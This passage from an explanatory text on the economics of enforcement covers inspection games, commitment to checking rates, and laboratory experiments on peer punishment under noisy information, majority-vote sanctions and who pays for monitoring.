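The group gains 2.4 tokens per member because members no longer withhold contributions. The fine also regains the role Becker gave it, because a heavier fine lets the inspector announce a lower checking rate without reducing contributions.

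However, an inspector whose income comes from rewards for catching people would not want to make this announcement. When everyone contributes, the inspector loses 1.2 tokens per member. By announcing 39% instead, the inspector could get everyone to withhold and earn almost 4.7 tokens per member. Maschler avoided this problem by assuming that the inspector considers a detected violation worse than compliance, which is reasonable for an arms-control agency but less so for an inspector paid for each violation caught.

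Many inspectors care about both detection rewards and the group's losses. Suppose the inspector receives 15 tokens per detection but also counts the 12 tokens that the group loses whenever a member withholds. Counting that loss has no effect when both sides choose at once, because a check doesn't recover the contribution, but it does affect the rate the inspector announces. Checking at 40% deters all free riding and costs the inspector 1.2 tokens per member. Just below 40%, everyone free rides and the inspector loses about 7.2 tokens per member, so the inspector chooses deterrence. If the reward rises to 40 tokens, the inspector gains about 2.8 tokens per member at the lower rate and prefers to let everyone free ride. Without commitment, the same increase would have reduced free riding from 20% to 7.5%. A group that relies on an announced rate should therefore set the rate itself or pay the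 inspector in a way that doesn't depend on catching people.

### Who moves first?

Tsebelis concluded that heavier fines leave free riding unchanged, but this result depends on both sides choosing at once. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, objected that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They thought it more realistic to model the police as announcing a policy and sticking to it, even if another policy would suit them better once offenders had responded.

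They also argued that, even when nobody moves first, the conclusion holds only if choices are all-or-nothing and changes in the payoffs are small. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, quotes their comparison with a shopper who finds apples too expensive. If the price falls a little, a shopper who must buy 50 apples or none may still buy none, but one who can buy single apples may buy two or three.

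Tsebelis replied with a model in which even large changes in the penalty had no effect, and attributed their result to the shape of the payoffs they had assumed. Franckx found that both sides were partly right. When people can break a rule to several degrees, fines determine which degrees they choose between, but not how often they choose each one.

For example, in a version of the token game, members can contribute 20 tokens, 10 or none, and the fine for contributing nothing is 30. A check still costs the inspector 3, and the reward is 15 for catching someone who gave nothing and 5 for catching someone who gave half.

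| Fine for giving half | Chance of a check | Members' behaviour | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% give half, 40% give everything | 14 |
| 12 | 50% | 60% give half, 40% give everything | 14 |
| 20 | 40% | 20% give nothing, 80% give everything | 16 |

Raising the fine from 10 to 12 only reduces the number of checks, as Tsebelis would predict. Once the fine passes 15, giving half is no longer worthwhile at any checking rate that would tempt members to withhold, and behaviour changes abruptly. This part of the dispute is about how much the fine has to change to affect behaviour. The argument about who moves first is harder to settle because it depends on whether a real inspector can keep a promise.

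### A promise that is costly to keep

If the announcement deters free riding, the checks will catch no one, and the inspector would again rather skip them. If members expect the inspector to do so, they will ignore the announcement, and the game will return to its old equilibrium.

Members would also find it hard to catch a cheating inspector. Over ten rounds, a group of four should see about 16 checks at the promised rate of 40%. An inspector who quietly cut the rate to 30% would make about 12, but an honest inspector would also make 12 or fewer about one time in eight. von Stengel describes a more reliable arrangement, in which a "roulette wheel" or similar device with a verifiable probability determines whether the inspector checks. Members can then confirm that the inspector followed the result, instead of inferring the rate from the checks they experience.

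A further difficulty for public authorities is that policy-makers usually delegate policing to agencies with motives of their own (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015, *Residual Deterrence*). Potential offenders may therefore learn more from recent convictions than from announcements. For example, an earlier study found that bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after the US Department of Justice prosecuted price fixing in their region.

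Dilmé and Garrett show how a conviction can deter firms from offending for some time even when the regulator has not committed to a checking schedule. Their regulator earns a reward for each conviction and pays a cost to start or stop inspecting, perhaps because staff must learn about a market or move to another one. A conviction reveals that the regulator was inspecting. If firms kept offending at the usual rate, the regulator would not pay to stop. Firms would then know it was still inspecting, and none would want to offend. In equilibrium, firms therefore stop offending for several periods, which makes it worthwhile for the regulator to stop inspecting some of the time. This deterrence disappears as the cost of switching shrinks.

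In this model, a permanently higher fine leads to more offending in the long run, because the regulator inspects less and obtains fewer convictions, which leads to fewer quiet spells. Dilmé and Garrett warn that this result is sensitive to the details of the model.

### A fixed number of inspections

Commitment can also matter when the inspector has a limited stock of checks. The smallest case is Dresher's smuggling game, with two nights, one inspection and at most one trip. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the inspector's payoffs on the first night are:

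| | Smuggler waits | Smuggler travels |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector saves the check | 0 | −1 |

The payoff for a smuggler who waits depends on whether the inspector has already used the check by the second night. If so, the smuggler makes a safe trip that night, and otherwise makes no trip.

In equilibrium, the inspector checks on the first night with probability 1/3, as before, and loses 1/3 on average whatever the smuggler does. The table also gives the smuggler's equilibrium strategy. If the smuggler travels on the first night with probability *y*, the inspector's expected payoff is 2*y* − 1 from checking and −*y* from saving the check. These are equal when *y* is also 1/3.

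Longer games can be solved in the same way, since each night presents a similar table whose entries are the values of the shorter games that might follow. Dresher worked out the values for two cases but not the inspection probabilities, which von Stengel supplied. Let *s*(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose at most *m* nights out of *n*. If the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful trip, an inspector with *m* checks left for *n* nights should check tonight with probability

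*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*).

With two nights and one check, this is 1/3 as before. With ten nights, the formula gives these results for a smuggler who can make one trip:

| Checks available | Chance of a check on the first night | Smuggler's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |

An inspector with a single check should use it on each of the first nine nights with probability 1/11 and on the last with probability 2/11. The last night needs more protection because a smuggler who waits until then does not risk the penalty. The smuggler travels if the check has already been used and otherwise stays at home, knowing that it is coming that night.

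The same plan works against a smuggler who can make several trips, but only if the penalty for each trip is proportional to what that trip would have earned. The inspector doesn't need to know how many trips have succeeded.

Committing to a checking schedule doesn't change the average payoffs when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but it helps the inspector when a detected violation is bad for both. Suppose that catching the smuggler now gives the inspector a loss of 0.5, perhaps because it shows that the border controls have failed to deter. Without commitment, the smuggler travels on the first night with probability 2/3. If the inspector commits to the same 1/3 chance of a check on the first night, the smuggler waits, and travels on the second night only if the inspector has used the check. The chance of a trip falls from 78% to 33%, and the inspector's average loss falls from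 2/3 to 1/3.

Von Stengel proves that the same pattern holds in longer games. The inspectee obeys the rules while any inspections remain, and then violates as often as possible. Unlike in the token game, commitment cannot achieve full compliance here, because the inspector eventually runs out of inspections.

### Checks that depend on past behaviour

An inspector who meets the same people repeatedly can use future checks as part of the penalty. This may explain why many firms seem to comply with environmental regulations even though inspections are rare and the law limits fines. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a scheme that divides firms into two groups. The inspector rarely checks firms in the lenient group, but moves any violator caught there to a strict group with more checks and higher fines. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning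 to the lenient one.

Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student chose whether to comply 61 times, across seven sequences of periods. After each period, the sequence had a 90% chance of continuing. The computer inspected students in the lenient group 20% of the time and fined violators 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, it inspected students 50% of the time and fined violators 300.

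When compliance costs 200, a student in the strict group who thinks only about the current period should violate, because the average fine is 150. The chance of returning to the lenient group can reverse this. Suppose a student who passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning. Complying in the strict group and violating in the lenient one then costs about 877 on average over the rest of the sequence, compared with 1,500 for always violating. Harrington's scheme therefore gets more compliance than the fine alone would, an effect known as enforcement leverage. If the chance of returning is only 10%, the same plan costs about 1,737, so the student should violate in the strict group too.

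The results for the strict group were as follows:

| Cost of complying | Chance of returning after passing | Violations, predicted | Violations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

Violations fell significantly at all three costs when the chance of returning was higher, although the theory predicts an effect only at a cost of 200. At that cost, the difference was 12 percentage points, not the predicted 100. With experience, violations at a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of returning fell somewhat, to 29% in the last three sequences. An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller tested a similar case with neutral wording and found 75% compliance in the strict group, compared with 63% at Purdue.

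Cason and Gangadharan found that a model of error-prone choice with one estimated parameter came within 14 percentage points of every observed rate. Risk aversion did not help explain the errors. Such errors can undermine a finely tuned schedule. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme leaves firms only just willing to comply, so firms that make these errors would comply only about half the time.

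An announced rate of 41% in the token game has the same weakness. If members' choices are as noisy as in the earlier token-game example, almost half of them would still withhold. At a rate of 80%, only about 8% would withhold. The extra checks would cost 1.2 tokens per member but prevent the loss of almost 5 tokens in contributions.

Even if firms calculate perfectly, leverage produces only partial compliance, because they violate whenever they are in the lenient group. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of returning to that group, they would spend about 69% of their time in it. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether inspectors keep their promises, since the inspector was a computer.

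Joseph Greenberg's 1984 scheme uses a harsher threat. It adds a third group for repeat offenders, who are checked in every period and can never leave. If people are patient enough, the fear of ending up there can make violations very rare, however few checks the authority can make. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, everyone eventually ends up in the third group.

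### One inspector for several people

A schedule can also use competition between the agents it covers. In *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017), an inspector can check only one of two agents in each period. An agent who commits a violation gains 1 if unchecked and loses 0.7 if checked. An agent who considers only the current period therefore complies only if the chance of a check is at least 59%, and one inspector cannot check both agents that often.

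No schedule can deter both agents forever. At least one of them is checked with probability at most one half in the first period, and that agent would gain by violating once and complying from then on. The inspector must therefore tolerate some violations, and does best to postpone them and use them as rewards.

In Solan and Zhao's optimal schedule, both agents start with the same number of points. When one agent passes an inspection, that agent gains points and the other loses some. The agent with more points faces fewer checks but has more to lose, since anyone caught violating faces a check in every later period. Once one agent has no points left, that agent faces a 59% chance of a check in every period and always complies. After the other agent passes one more inspection, the inspector lets that agent violate unobserved at regular intervals in return for complying in between.

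Taking points from an agent for not being inspected does not weaken deterrence, though it seems unfair. An agent deciding whether to violate compares the payoff from being caught with the payoff from being found compliant. Without an inspection, the payoff is the same whether or not the agent violates, so a reward for not being inspected would add no deterrence.

Solan and Zhao measure the inspector's loss by counting violations, weighting each period 10% less than the one before. If both agents always violated, the loss would be 20. The best version of Greenberg's three-group scheme reduces it to about 7.5, and the points schedule to 0.36. Almost all of this improvement comes from a threat that the inspector never has to carry out if checks are accurate and the agents calculate correctly. A single false alarm would commit the inspector to watching one agent forever and leave the other free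 to violate. Solan and Zhao leave open how to design a schedule for imperfect checks.

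## What happens when members punish each other on faulty information?

In many groups without an inspector, such as flatmates, fishing crews and the partners in a small firm, members monitor one another. A member who suspects somebody of shirking may complain, refuse a favour or do worse. Experimenters study this with peer punishment, in which one member pays to reduce another's payoff. Selfish players would not pay in the last round of a game, because punishment can no longer change anyone's behaviour. Knowing this, they would not pay in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. In theory, then, the power to punish makes no difference, however accurate the information is.

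Faulty information makes a large difference in laboratory experiments. Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that people pay to punish free riders, and that groups reach high contributions when members can punish and see exactly what the others gave. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, measured the effect in a ten-round version of the four-member token game. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Members contributed 16.8 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 9.2 in groups that could not punish.

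Punishment also uses up tokens, so its benefit takes time to appear. In a 2008 experiment, Gächter, Renner and Sefton let groups play for 50 rounds. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, report that these groups lost more from punishment than they gained for roughly the first ten rounds. After that, contributions stayed high and members rarely needed to punish. Average earnings over the whole game were higher than without punishment.

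### One false record in ten

Ambrus and Greiner then ran a similar 50-round experiment with imperfect records. Their subjects were 339 students in Sydney, who played in fixed groups of three. In each round, a member either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member of the group. Each member earned 30 tokens if all contributed and 20 if nobody did.

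In some groups, members saw one another's true choices. In the others, they saw a public record that showed one contribution in ten, picked at random, as a non-contribution. The record never showed a free rider as a contributor. Earnings depended on what members had actually done, but members did not learn them until the end.

Some groups could not punish. With regular punishment, each token spent took three from the target, up to what the target had earned in that round. With strong punishment, each token took six, without limit. These were the averages per round:

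| Punishment | Contribution, exact records | Net earnings, exact records | Contribution, 10% false | Net earnings, 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

Punishment significantly raised contributions in every comparison with groups that could not punish, but its effect on earnings is less clear. With exact records, only the difference between strong punishment and none is significant. With false records, groups with regular punishment earned significantly less than groups with strong punishment. They also earned less than groups without punishment, a difference that is significant at the 5% level in a regression using all the treatments but not in a direct comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). Ambrus and Greiner (2012) rely on the regression when they write in the published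 article's abstract that regular punishment significantly lowers earnings.

The false records made no significant difference to earnings in groups that could not punish, but they significantly reduced earnings under regular punishment. Under strong punishment, the reduction was only marginally significant.

In groups with regular punishment and false records, members ended with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions gained each member about 4.8 tokens a round, but punishment cost each about 5.7.

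### Why a small error does so much damage

With an error rate of 10%, at least one member has a false record in 27% of rounds when all three contribute. Bad records also become less reliable as the group becomes more cooperative, and if everyone contributes, every bad record is false. Under regular punishment, members contributed 48% of the time, and about 8% of those with a bad record had in fact contributed. Under strong punishment, they contributed 80% of the time, and that share rose to about 29%.

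Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round, and that heavier punishment had a larger effect. Contributors who could see that a false record had caused their punishment reacted less strongly, but on balance they still cut back. Free riders became more likely to contribute after being punished.

False records explain only part of the misdirected punishment. Even members whose record correctly showed a contribution received about twice as much regular punishment when records were unreliable. Some of this may have been revenge, or a late response to an earlier offence. But a few members punished contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Researchers call this antisocial punishment.

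Regular punishment was also too light. With false records, a member who withheld lost about 6.7 tokens to punishment on average, and one who contributed lost about 1.8. The difference of about 5 tokens was half of the 10 a member gained by withholding. Under strong punishment the difference was about 7.6 tokens. These averages probably understate the threat of punishment, because most free riding happened in groups that punished too little to stop it.

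When records were exact, groups that contributed fully at both the start and the end of the game never punished anyone. With false records and regular punishment, no group contributed fully at both points. With strong punishment, some groups did, but they kept paying for a small amount of punishment during the game.

### How heavy should punishment be?

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, calculated the lightest punishment that makes contributing worthwhile when signals are unreliable. In their game, members contribute an even number of tokens from 0 to 20. The signal is right with probability λ and otherwise shows one of the other ten amounts at random. In a group of four with the payoffs of the token game, each token that the signal reports as missing should cost its owner

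6/(11λ − 1) tokens.

With exact signals this is 0.6, the same fine as in the token game. As with any noisy signal, the penalty must rise as the signals get worse. If punishers pay one token for every three they take away, the formula implies these losses for a group in which everybody contributes 20:

| Signals that are right | Penalty per token reported missing | Average loss to each contributor from penalties | Average loss including the cost of punishing |
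|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 7.3 | 9.8 |

Full cooperation gains each member 12 tokens. A group that punished in this way would keep almost all of that gain when one signal in ten is wrong, and less than a fifth of it when half are wrong.

Real groups do much worse than this. Grechenig and colleagues tested the same three levels of accuracy on 192 subjects in Bonn, giving each member their own signal about each of the others. Subjects punished more often when signals were less accurate, although the researchers had expected doubt about who deserved it to make them punish less. They punished in 13% of the cases where they could with exact signals, 18% when nine signals in ten were right, and 25% when half were right. They also punished more lightly each time, spending 2.2 tokens with exact signals and 1.8 with the worst ones. Only the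 differences between the exact and the worst signals were even marginally significant. A group with poor signals needs heavy penalties closely tied to the reported shortfall, but these subjects spread light penalties over more people.

The table shows the results. A group that achieves 0% of the possible gain does no better than one in which nobody contributes or punishes. The figures for groups with exact signals and no punishment come from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

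| Signals that are right | Could members punish? | Average contribution | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

When one signal in ten was wrong, contributions stayed high but members kept punishing each other, so they ended up about as well off as groups that could not punish. When half of the signals were wrong, the power to punish made groups significantly worse off. Mengel and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment at Essex, where members who could punish individuals after seeing unreliable reports earned less than members who could not punish.

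Punished subjects did not make allowances for mistakes. Those who had contributed less than the group's average raised their contribution in the next round by about 0.7 tokens for each punishment token they received, while those who had contributed the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.5. Neither reaction differed significantly with the accuracy of the signals, although contributors had good reason to think a punishment was an honest error when signals were poor.

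Grechenig and colleagues conclude that rules that forbid punishment without good evidence, such as a high standard of proof in court, can make a group better off. Their results support this when the signals about contributions are very inaccurate. When one signal in ten was wrong, a ban would have made little difference over ten rounds.

### Punishments that misfire

Punishment can also go wrong when everybody knows who contributed. In an online experiment, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, showed all contributions exactly but made the size of fines unpredictable in some groups. In the control groups, every unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In the others, the amount was random, ranging from 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6, but always averaged 3.

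The 320 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, but the researchers shuffled the members within each group every round so that nobody could tell who was who. Players under the most unpredictable fines earned an average of 5.6 units a round, 45% less than the 10.1 units earned in the control groups. Each player would have earned 10 units if nobody had contributed or punished, so even the control groups gained almost nothing from cooperation on balance.

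About three quarters of the drop came from extra punishment and the rest from lower contributions. The share of players who punished at least one person in a round rose from 35% to 53%, and spending on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher roughly doubled. Even the mildest uncertainty, with fines varying only between 2 and 4, reduced the share of players who contributed at least 8 of their 10 units from 62% to 35%.

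It is unclear why such a small variation would matter so much when the average fine was the same. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that an unexpectedly heavy fine feels unfair and provokes spite, but they did not test this. They also dropped 16 of their 96 groups because members repeatedly failed to respond, which is common online but means that the remaining groups may differ from one another. At least one earlier study had found that random fines changed neither punishment nor cooperation.

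Punishment can also fail simply because it isn't carried out. Sousa (2010) found that the power to punish did not raise cooperation when the experimenter rarely carried out the punishments.

### Majority votes

If spite and retaliation cause much of the damage, a group might do better by requiring several members to agree before anyone is punished. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, tested this on 480 subjects in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, each member either kept 50 points or contributed all of them, which gave each of the five members 15 points. Everyone earned 75 points if all contributed and 50 if nobody did. As in the earlier experiment, the public record was either exact or showed one contribution in ten as a non-contribution.

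In some groups, each member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. In others, members voted on whether to punish each person. If at least three of a person's four groupmates voted to punish, that person lost 60 points and all four groupmates paid 5 each. In the remaining groups, the computer picked one of the four groupmates at random and applied that member's decision as though all four had made it. Under every rule, then, when the whole group punished someone, that person lost 60 points and each groupmate paid 5.

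| Who decides | Contribution, exact records | Earnings, exact records | Contribution, 10% false | Earnings, 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | 23.3 | 53.7 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Majority vote | 36.8 | 65.2 | 27.6 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 27.6 | 49.6 | 21.0 | 45.9 |

Groups that voted earned significantly more than the others, with or without false records. Only their earnings fell significantly when records became unreliable, probably because they had the most to lose.

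With unreliable records, members who had not contributed lost an average of between 8 and 9 points a round to punishment, whether people voted or acted alone. But members whose record showed a contribution lost about 2 points a round when people acted alone and almost nothing when they voted. A few people always wanted to punish a contributor, but they rarely got a majority.

A vote could not correct a false record, because all the voters saw the same one. Contributors, including those with a false record, still lost an average of 2 points a round under voting, compared with 3.4 when members punished individually.

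### When voting fails

van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their 252 subjects in Utrecht played in groups of six, with new partners in each round. A member could keep 20 tokens or contribute them for a return of 0.4 to everyone, so withholding gained 12 tokens. With noise, each member had a separate 20% chance of seeing a contributor as a free rider or a free rider as a contributor. It cost 2 tokens to take 6 from somebody, and only those who had asked for the punishment paid.

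Under one rule, members acted alone. Under the others, a punishment took effect only if at least two or at least three members had asked for it. All groups first played 15 rounds without punishment. The table shows how the following 15 rounds differed, according to the researchers' statistical model:

| Rule | Cooperation, exact signals | Earnings, exact signals | Cooperation, 20% errors | Earnings, 20% errors |
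|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | +42 points | +2.9 | +30 points | −1.7 |
| Two must agree | +71 points | +12.6 | −3 points | −2.6 |
| Three must agree | +77 points | +16.9 | +4 points | −1.3 |

Requiring agreement helped a great deal when signals were exact, as it had in Sydney. When signals contained errors, the rules that required agreement did not raise cooperation, and members earned less under every rule than they had without punishment.

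Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected a different result. When members see separate signals, a vote can prevent punishments caused by honest mistakes as well as those caused by spite. Suppose three members of a group are willing to punish anyone they see free riding. If they act alone, a contributor has a 49% chance of being punished by at least one of them. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.8%, but all three will correctly identify a real free rider only 51% of the time.

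In this case, requiring two members to agree before punishing balances these risks best. Withholding a contribution then raises a member's expected punishment by 12.5 tokens, slightly more than the 12 tokens gained by withholding. The increase is 10.8 tokens if members can punish alone and 9.1 if three must agree. If all five other members were willing to punish, the strictest rule would deter free riding best.

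In practice, too few members asked for punishment. When information was faulty, subjects were 29 percentage points less likely to try to punish an apparent free rider if two had to agree than if they could act alone, even though their mistakes would have done less harm. The requirement that two agree then blocked most of the punishment that free riders should have received.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The Sydney groups were smaller, stayed together and had half the error rate. No free rider in them was ever recorded as a contributor, and all members shared the cost of a punishment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think that most of these features made cooperation easier. The shared record probably matters too, because members who want to punish free riders agree on whom to punish when they all see the same record, whereas members who see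 different records have to guess whether the others will join in.

Even with exact signals, a vote does not always help. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which requiring two punishers raised contributions and earnings, and another in which a stricter requirement lowered both. People acting alone often punished contributors in the first experiment but rarely did in the second, so the vote there had little such punishment to prevent and mostly protected free riders.

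### One designated punisher

A group can avoid the problem of agreement by letting only one person punish. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared this with peer punishment over 30 rounds. Each group had four contributors and an "authority", who benefited from the common account but could not contribute to it. Either the four contributors could punish each other or only the authority could punish them. A given punishment cost the group the same amount in both cases. Everyone saw the same signals, which were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

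Peers sometimes targeted above-average contributors for punishment, but authorities did not. This may be because an authority had no low contribution of their own to feel ashamed of and no punishment from the others to avenge. Still, contributions, punishment and total earnings did not differ significantly between groups with an authority and groups with peer punishment when signals were exact or right half the time.

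When signals were right 75% of the time, peers punished far more in the first half of the game and kept contributions higher in the second. The extra punishment offset the gains from the extra contributions, so total earnings again did not differ significantly. Each condition had only eight groups, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The authorities spared good contributors but punished less systematically as the signals got worse. A group with one punisher also depends entirely on that person's judgment. In Ambrus and Greiner's voting experiment, where the punisher was an ordinary member picked at random, contributors suffered more than under peer punishment, and earnings were no higher.

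### Choosing who punishes

In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups choose a punishment system by majority vote. Under the informal system, members punished each other. Under the formal system, a computer fined every reported free rider, and the group paid a fixed charge for this. Depending on the experimental condition, reports had a 10% chance of being wrong under one system, both or neither.

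| Reports that contain errors | Groups that chose the formal system |
|---|---|
| Neither system | About 50% |
| Informal system only | Over 90% |
| Formal system only | About 30% |
| Both systems | About 70% |

Groups preferred the system with better information. More surprisingly, the formal system became more popular when both systems had the same errors. This is partly because errors reduced earnings by about 20% under peer punishment but 12% under the formal system. However, the effect on votes persisted after Markussen and colleagues controlled for groups' earlier earnings under each system. They suggest that people find a mistaken fine easier to accept from an impersonal authority than from a fellow member, and that some are reluctant to punish a fellow member who might be innocent.

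This preference is consistent with Fischer and colleagues' finding that an authority does not improve results, because the two authorities were quite different. Markussen and colleagues used a computer, which never hesitates or takes revenge, whereas the authority in Fischer and colleagues' Bonn study was a person. The advantage that Markussen and colleagues found may therefore come from automatic fines, which commit the group in advance, rather than from central control.

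Automatic fines are still vulnerable to bad reports. In an earlier experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran, fining contributors by mistake hurt cooperation about as much as letting free riders escape, which is roughly what the inspection game implies. Yet when subjects could choose, they disliked mistaken fines more than missed free riders.

Nicklisch and colleagues had ten "citizens" each choose between a community where a human authority punished, one where members punished each other and one without punishment. The authority earned the citizens' average income before punishment and did not pay for the punishments, so it had a reason to enforce contributions and little reason to limit punishment. Peer punishment lost support when signals were unreliable. The community with an authority became the most popular only when signals were unreliable and the authority rarely punished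 people who had contributed.

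## Who pays for monitoring when monitors can free ride too?

The authority in Nicklisch and colleagues' experiment could punish without paying for it. In most groups somebody has to bear the burden, and monitoring is itself a public good. If one flatmate finds out who has been skipping the washing-up and complains, everybody gets a cleaner kitchen, but only the complainer has to put up with the argument. Second-order free riding means benefiting from others' monitoring or punishment without sharing the burden.

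Olson argued that large groups need coercion or separate private benefits to make their members contribute. Pamela Oliver replied in 1980 that somebody has to supply those punishments and rewards, which is a second collective action problem. She also showed that the cost of rewards rises with the number of people who contribute, while the cost of punishments rises with the number who don't. Rewards therefore suit a group that needs only a few contributors, and punishments suit one that needs nearly everyone.

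In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for a sanctioning system. Groups of four could contribute to a public good and to a fund used to punish whoever had contributed least. Selfish players would put nothing into either, but Yamagishi's subjects did pay into the fund, and this helped raise contributions to the public good.

The second-order problem is often milder than the original one. In the four-member token game, a member who contributes fully loses 12 tokens on balance, whatever the others do, but gives each of the other three 8 tokens. If one of those three could secure that contribution by spending 3 tokens on enforcement, that member would gain 5 even if nobody else helped, which makes enforcement a volunteer's dilemma.

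Hidden contributions make enforcement harder because someone must first find the free rider and then report them. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a book chapter on village resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, notes that a witness may stay silent for fear of the offender's anger, or may protect friends and accuse rivals. Anger can also help enforcement, because people who feel cheated may find holding back more painful than punishing, and so not want to leave the job to others.

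### Farmers who watch one another

In 1991 Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modelled farmers who share an irrigation channel and have no guard. The farmers take turns drawing water, and the one whose turn it is can take more than the rules allow, leaving less for those waiting. The waiting farmers can watch for theft.

FAO's *The Regulated Common Property*, another chapter of the same book, analyzes a modified version with one farmer taking water and one waiting. The two choose at the same time. Let *w* be the value of the extra water, *k* the cost of watching and *d* the chance that watching detects a theft. A detected thief gets no extra water and pays a fine *F* to the waiting farmer.

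| | Waiting farmer watches | Waiting farmer doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| Other farmer obeys the rules | Taker 0; waiter −*k* | Taker 0; waiter 0 |
| Other farmer steals | Taker (1 − *d*)*w* − *dF*; waiter *dF* − (1 − *d*)*w* − *k* | Taker *w*; waiter −*w* |

Watching a thief improves the waiting farmer's payoff by *d*(*F* + *w*) − *k*, since a detection brings in the fine and saves the water. It lowers the thief's payoff by *d*(*F* + *w*). If both farmers randomise, the equilibrium rates are

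theft = *k*/(*d*(*F* + *w*)) and watching = *w*/(*d*(*F* + *w*)).

Suppose the extra water is worth 10, the fine is 20 and watching costs 3. The type of equilibrium then depends on how well a watcher can see:

| Chance that watching detects a theft | Theft | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 33% |

When detection is very unlikely, watching isn't worthwhile. At a 20% chance of detection, the waiting farmer always watches, but stealing is still worthwhile. Above one third, theft would stop if the waiting farmer were certain to watch. The game then has the same circular structure as the inspection game, so theft persists even if watching always detects it.

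A heavier fine reduces theft in this game because the waiting farmer keeps the fine, as Munich's transport association kept its fines. More surprisingly, theft also falls when the water is more valuable. If the extra water is worth 15 instead of 10 and watching detects half of all thefts, theft falls from 20% to 17%. The waiting farmer has more to lose and watches 86% of the time instead of 67%.

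Weissing and Ostrom found two kinds of equilibrium when several farmers are waiting, and some theft occurs in both. In one, some farmers specialise in watching while the others rely on them. In the other, all the waiting farmers watch at the same rate, and theft increases with their number. The waiting farmers share the benefit of a detection equally whether or not they watched, so each has less to gain from watching in a larger group.

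An obvious remedy is to hire a guard, and guards are more common on larger irrigation systems. In a 1992 companion paper, Weissing and Ostrom modeled a guard who benefits from the saved water and also earns a reward for each theft detected. The guard sometimes reduces both theft and the farmers' own monitoring, but not always, perhaps because farmers watch less when someone else has the job.

The FAO chapter notes that Weissing and Ostrom do not explain how the farmers in their model agree on the fine or why a thief would pay it. Some authority must back the farmers, even though the game has no guard.

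### Why more watchers can mean more free riding

The numbers from the inspection game can illustrate two separate effects of group size. A member gains *g* = 12 by withholding and pays a fine of *F* = 30 if caught. Each of the other *n* − 1 members can check that person at a cost of *k* = 3. One check is enough to detect withholding, and detection gives each of the others *b* = 15, whether or not they checked.

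The member is indifferent between contributing and withholding when the chance that at least one person checks is *g*/*F*, or 40%. The chance that nobody checks is therefore 60%. If the others all check at the same rate, the chance that a particular *n* − 2 of them all fail to check is

(1 − *g*/*F*)^((*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1)).

A person's check makes a difference only in that case, and only if the member has withheld. Checking is worth its cost when the free-riding rate times this chance times *b* equals *k*. The free-riding rate is therefore

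(*k*/*b*)/(1 − *g*/*F*)^((*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1)).

| Group size | Chance that a given person checks | Average number of checks | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.47 | 28% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.50 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.51 | 33% |

Free riding rises with group size because each check is more likely to duplicate someone else's, so people keep checking only if there are more free riders to find. The group also carries out slightly more checks without catching free riders any more reliably. But the damage is limited because the rate of free riding never quite reaches one third.

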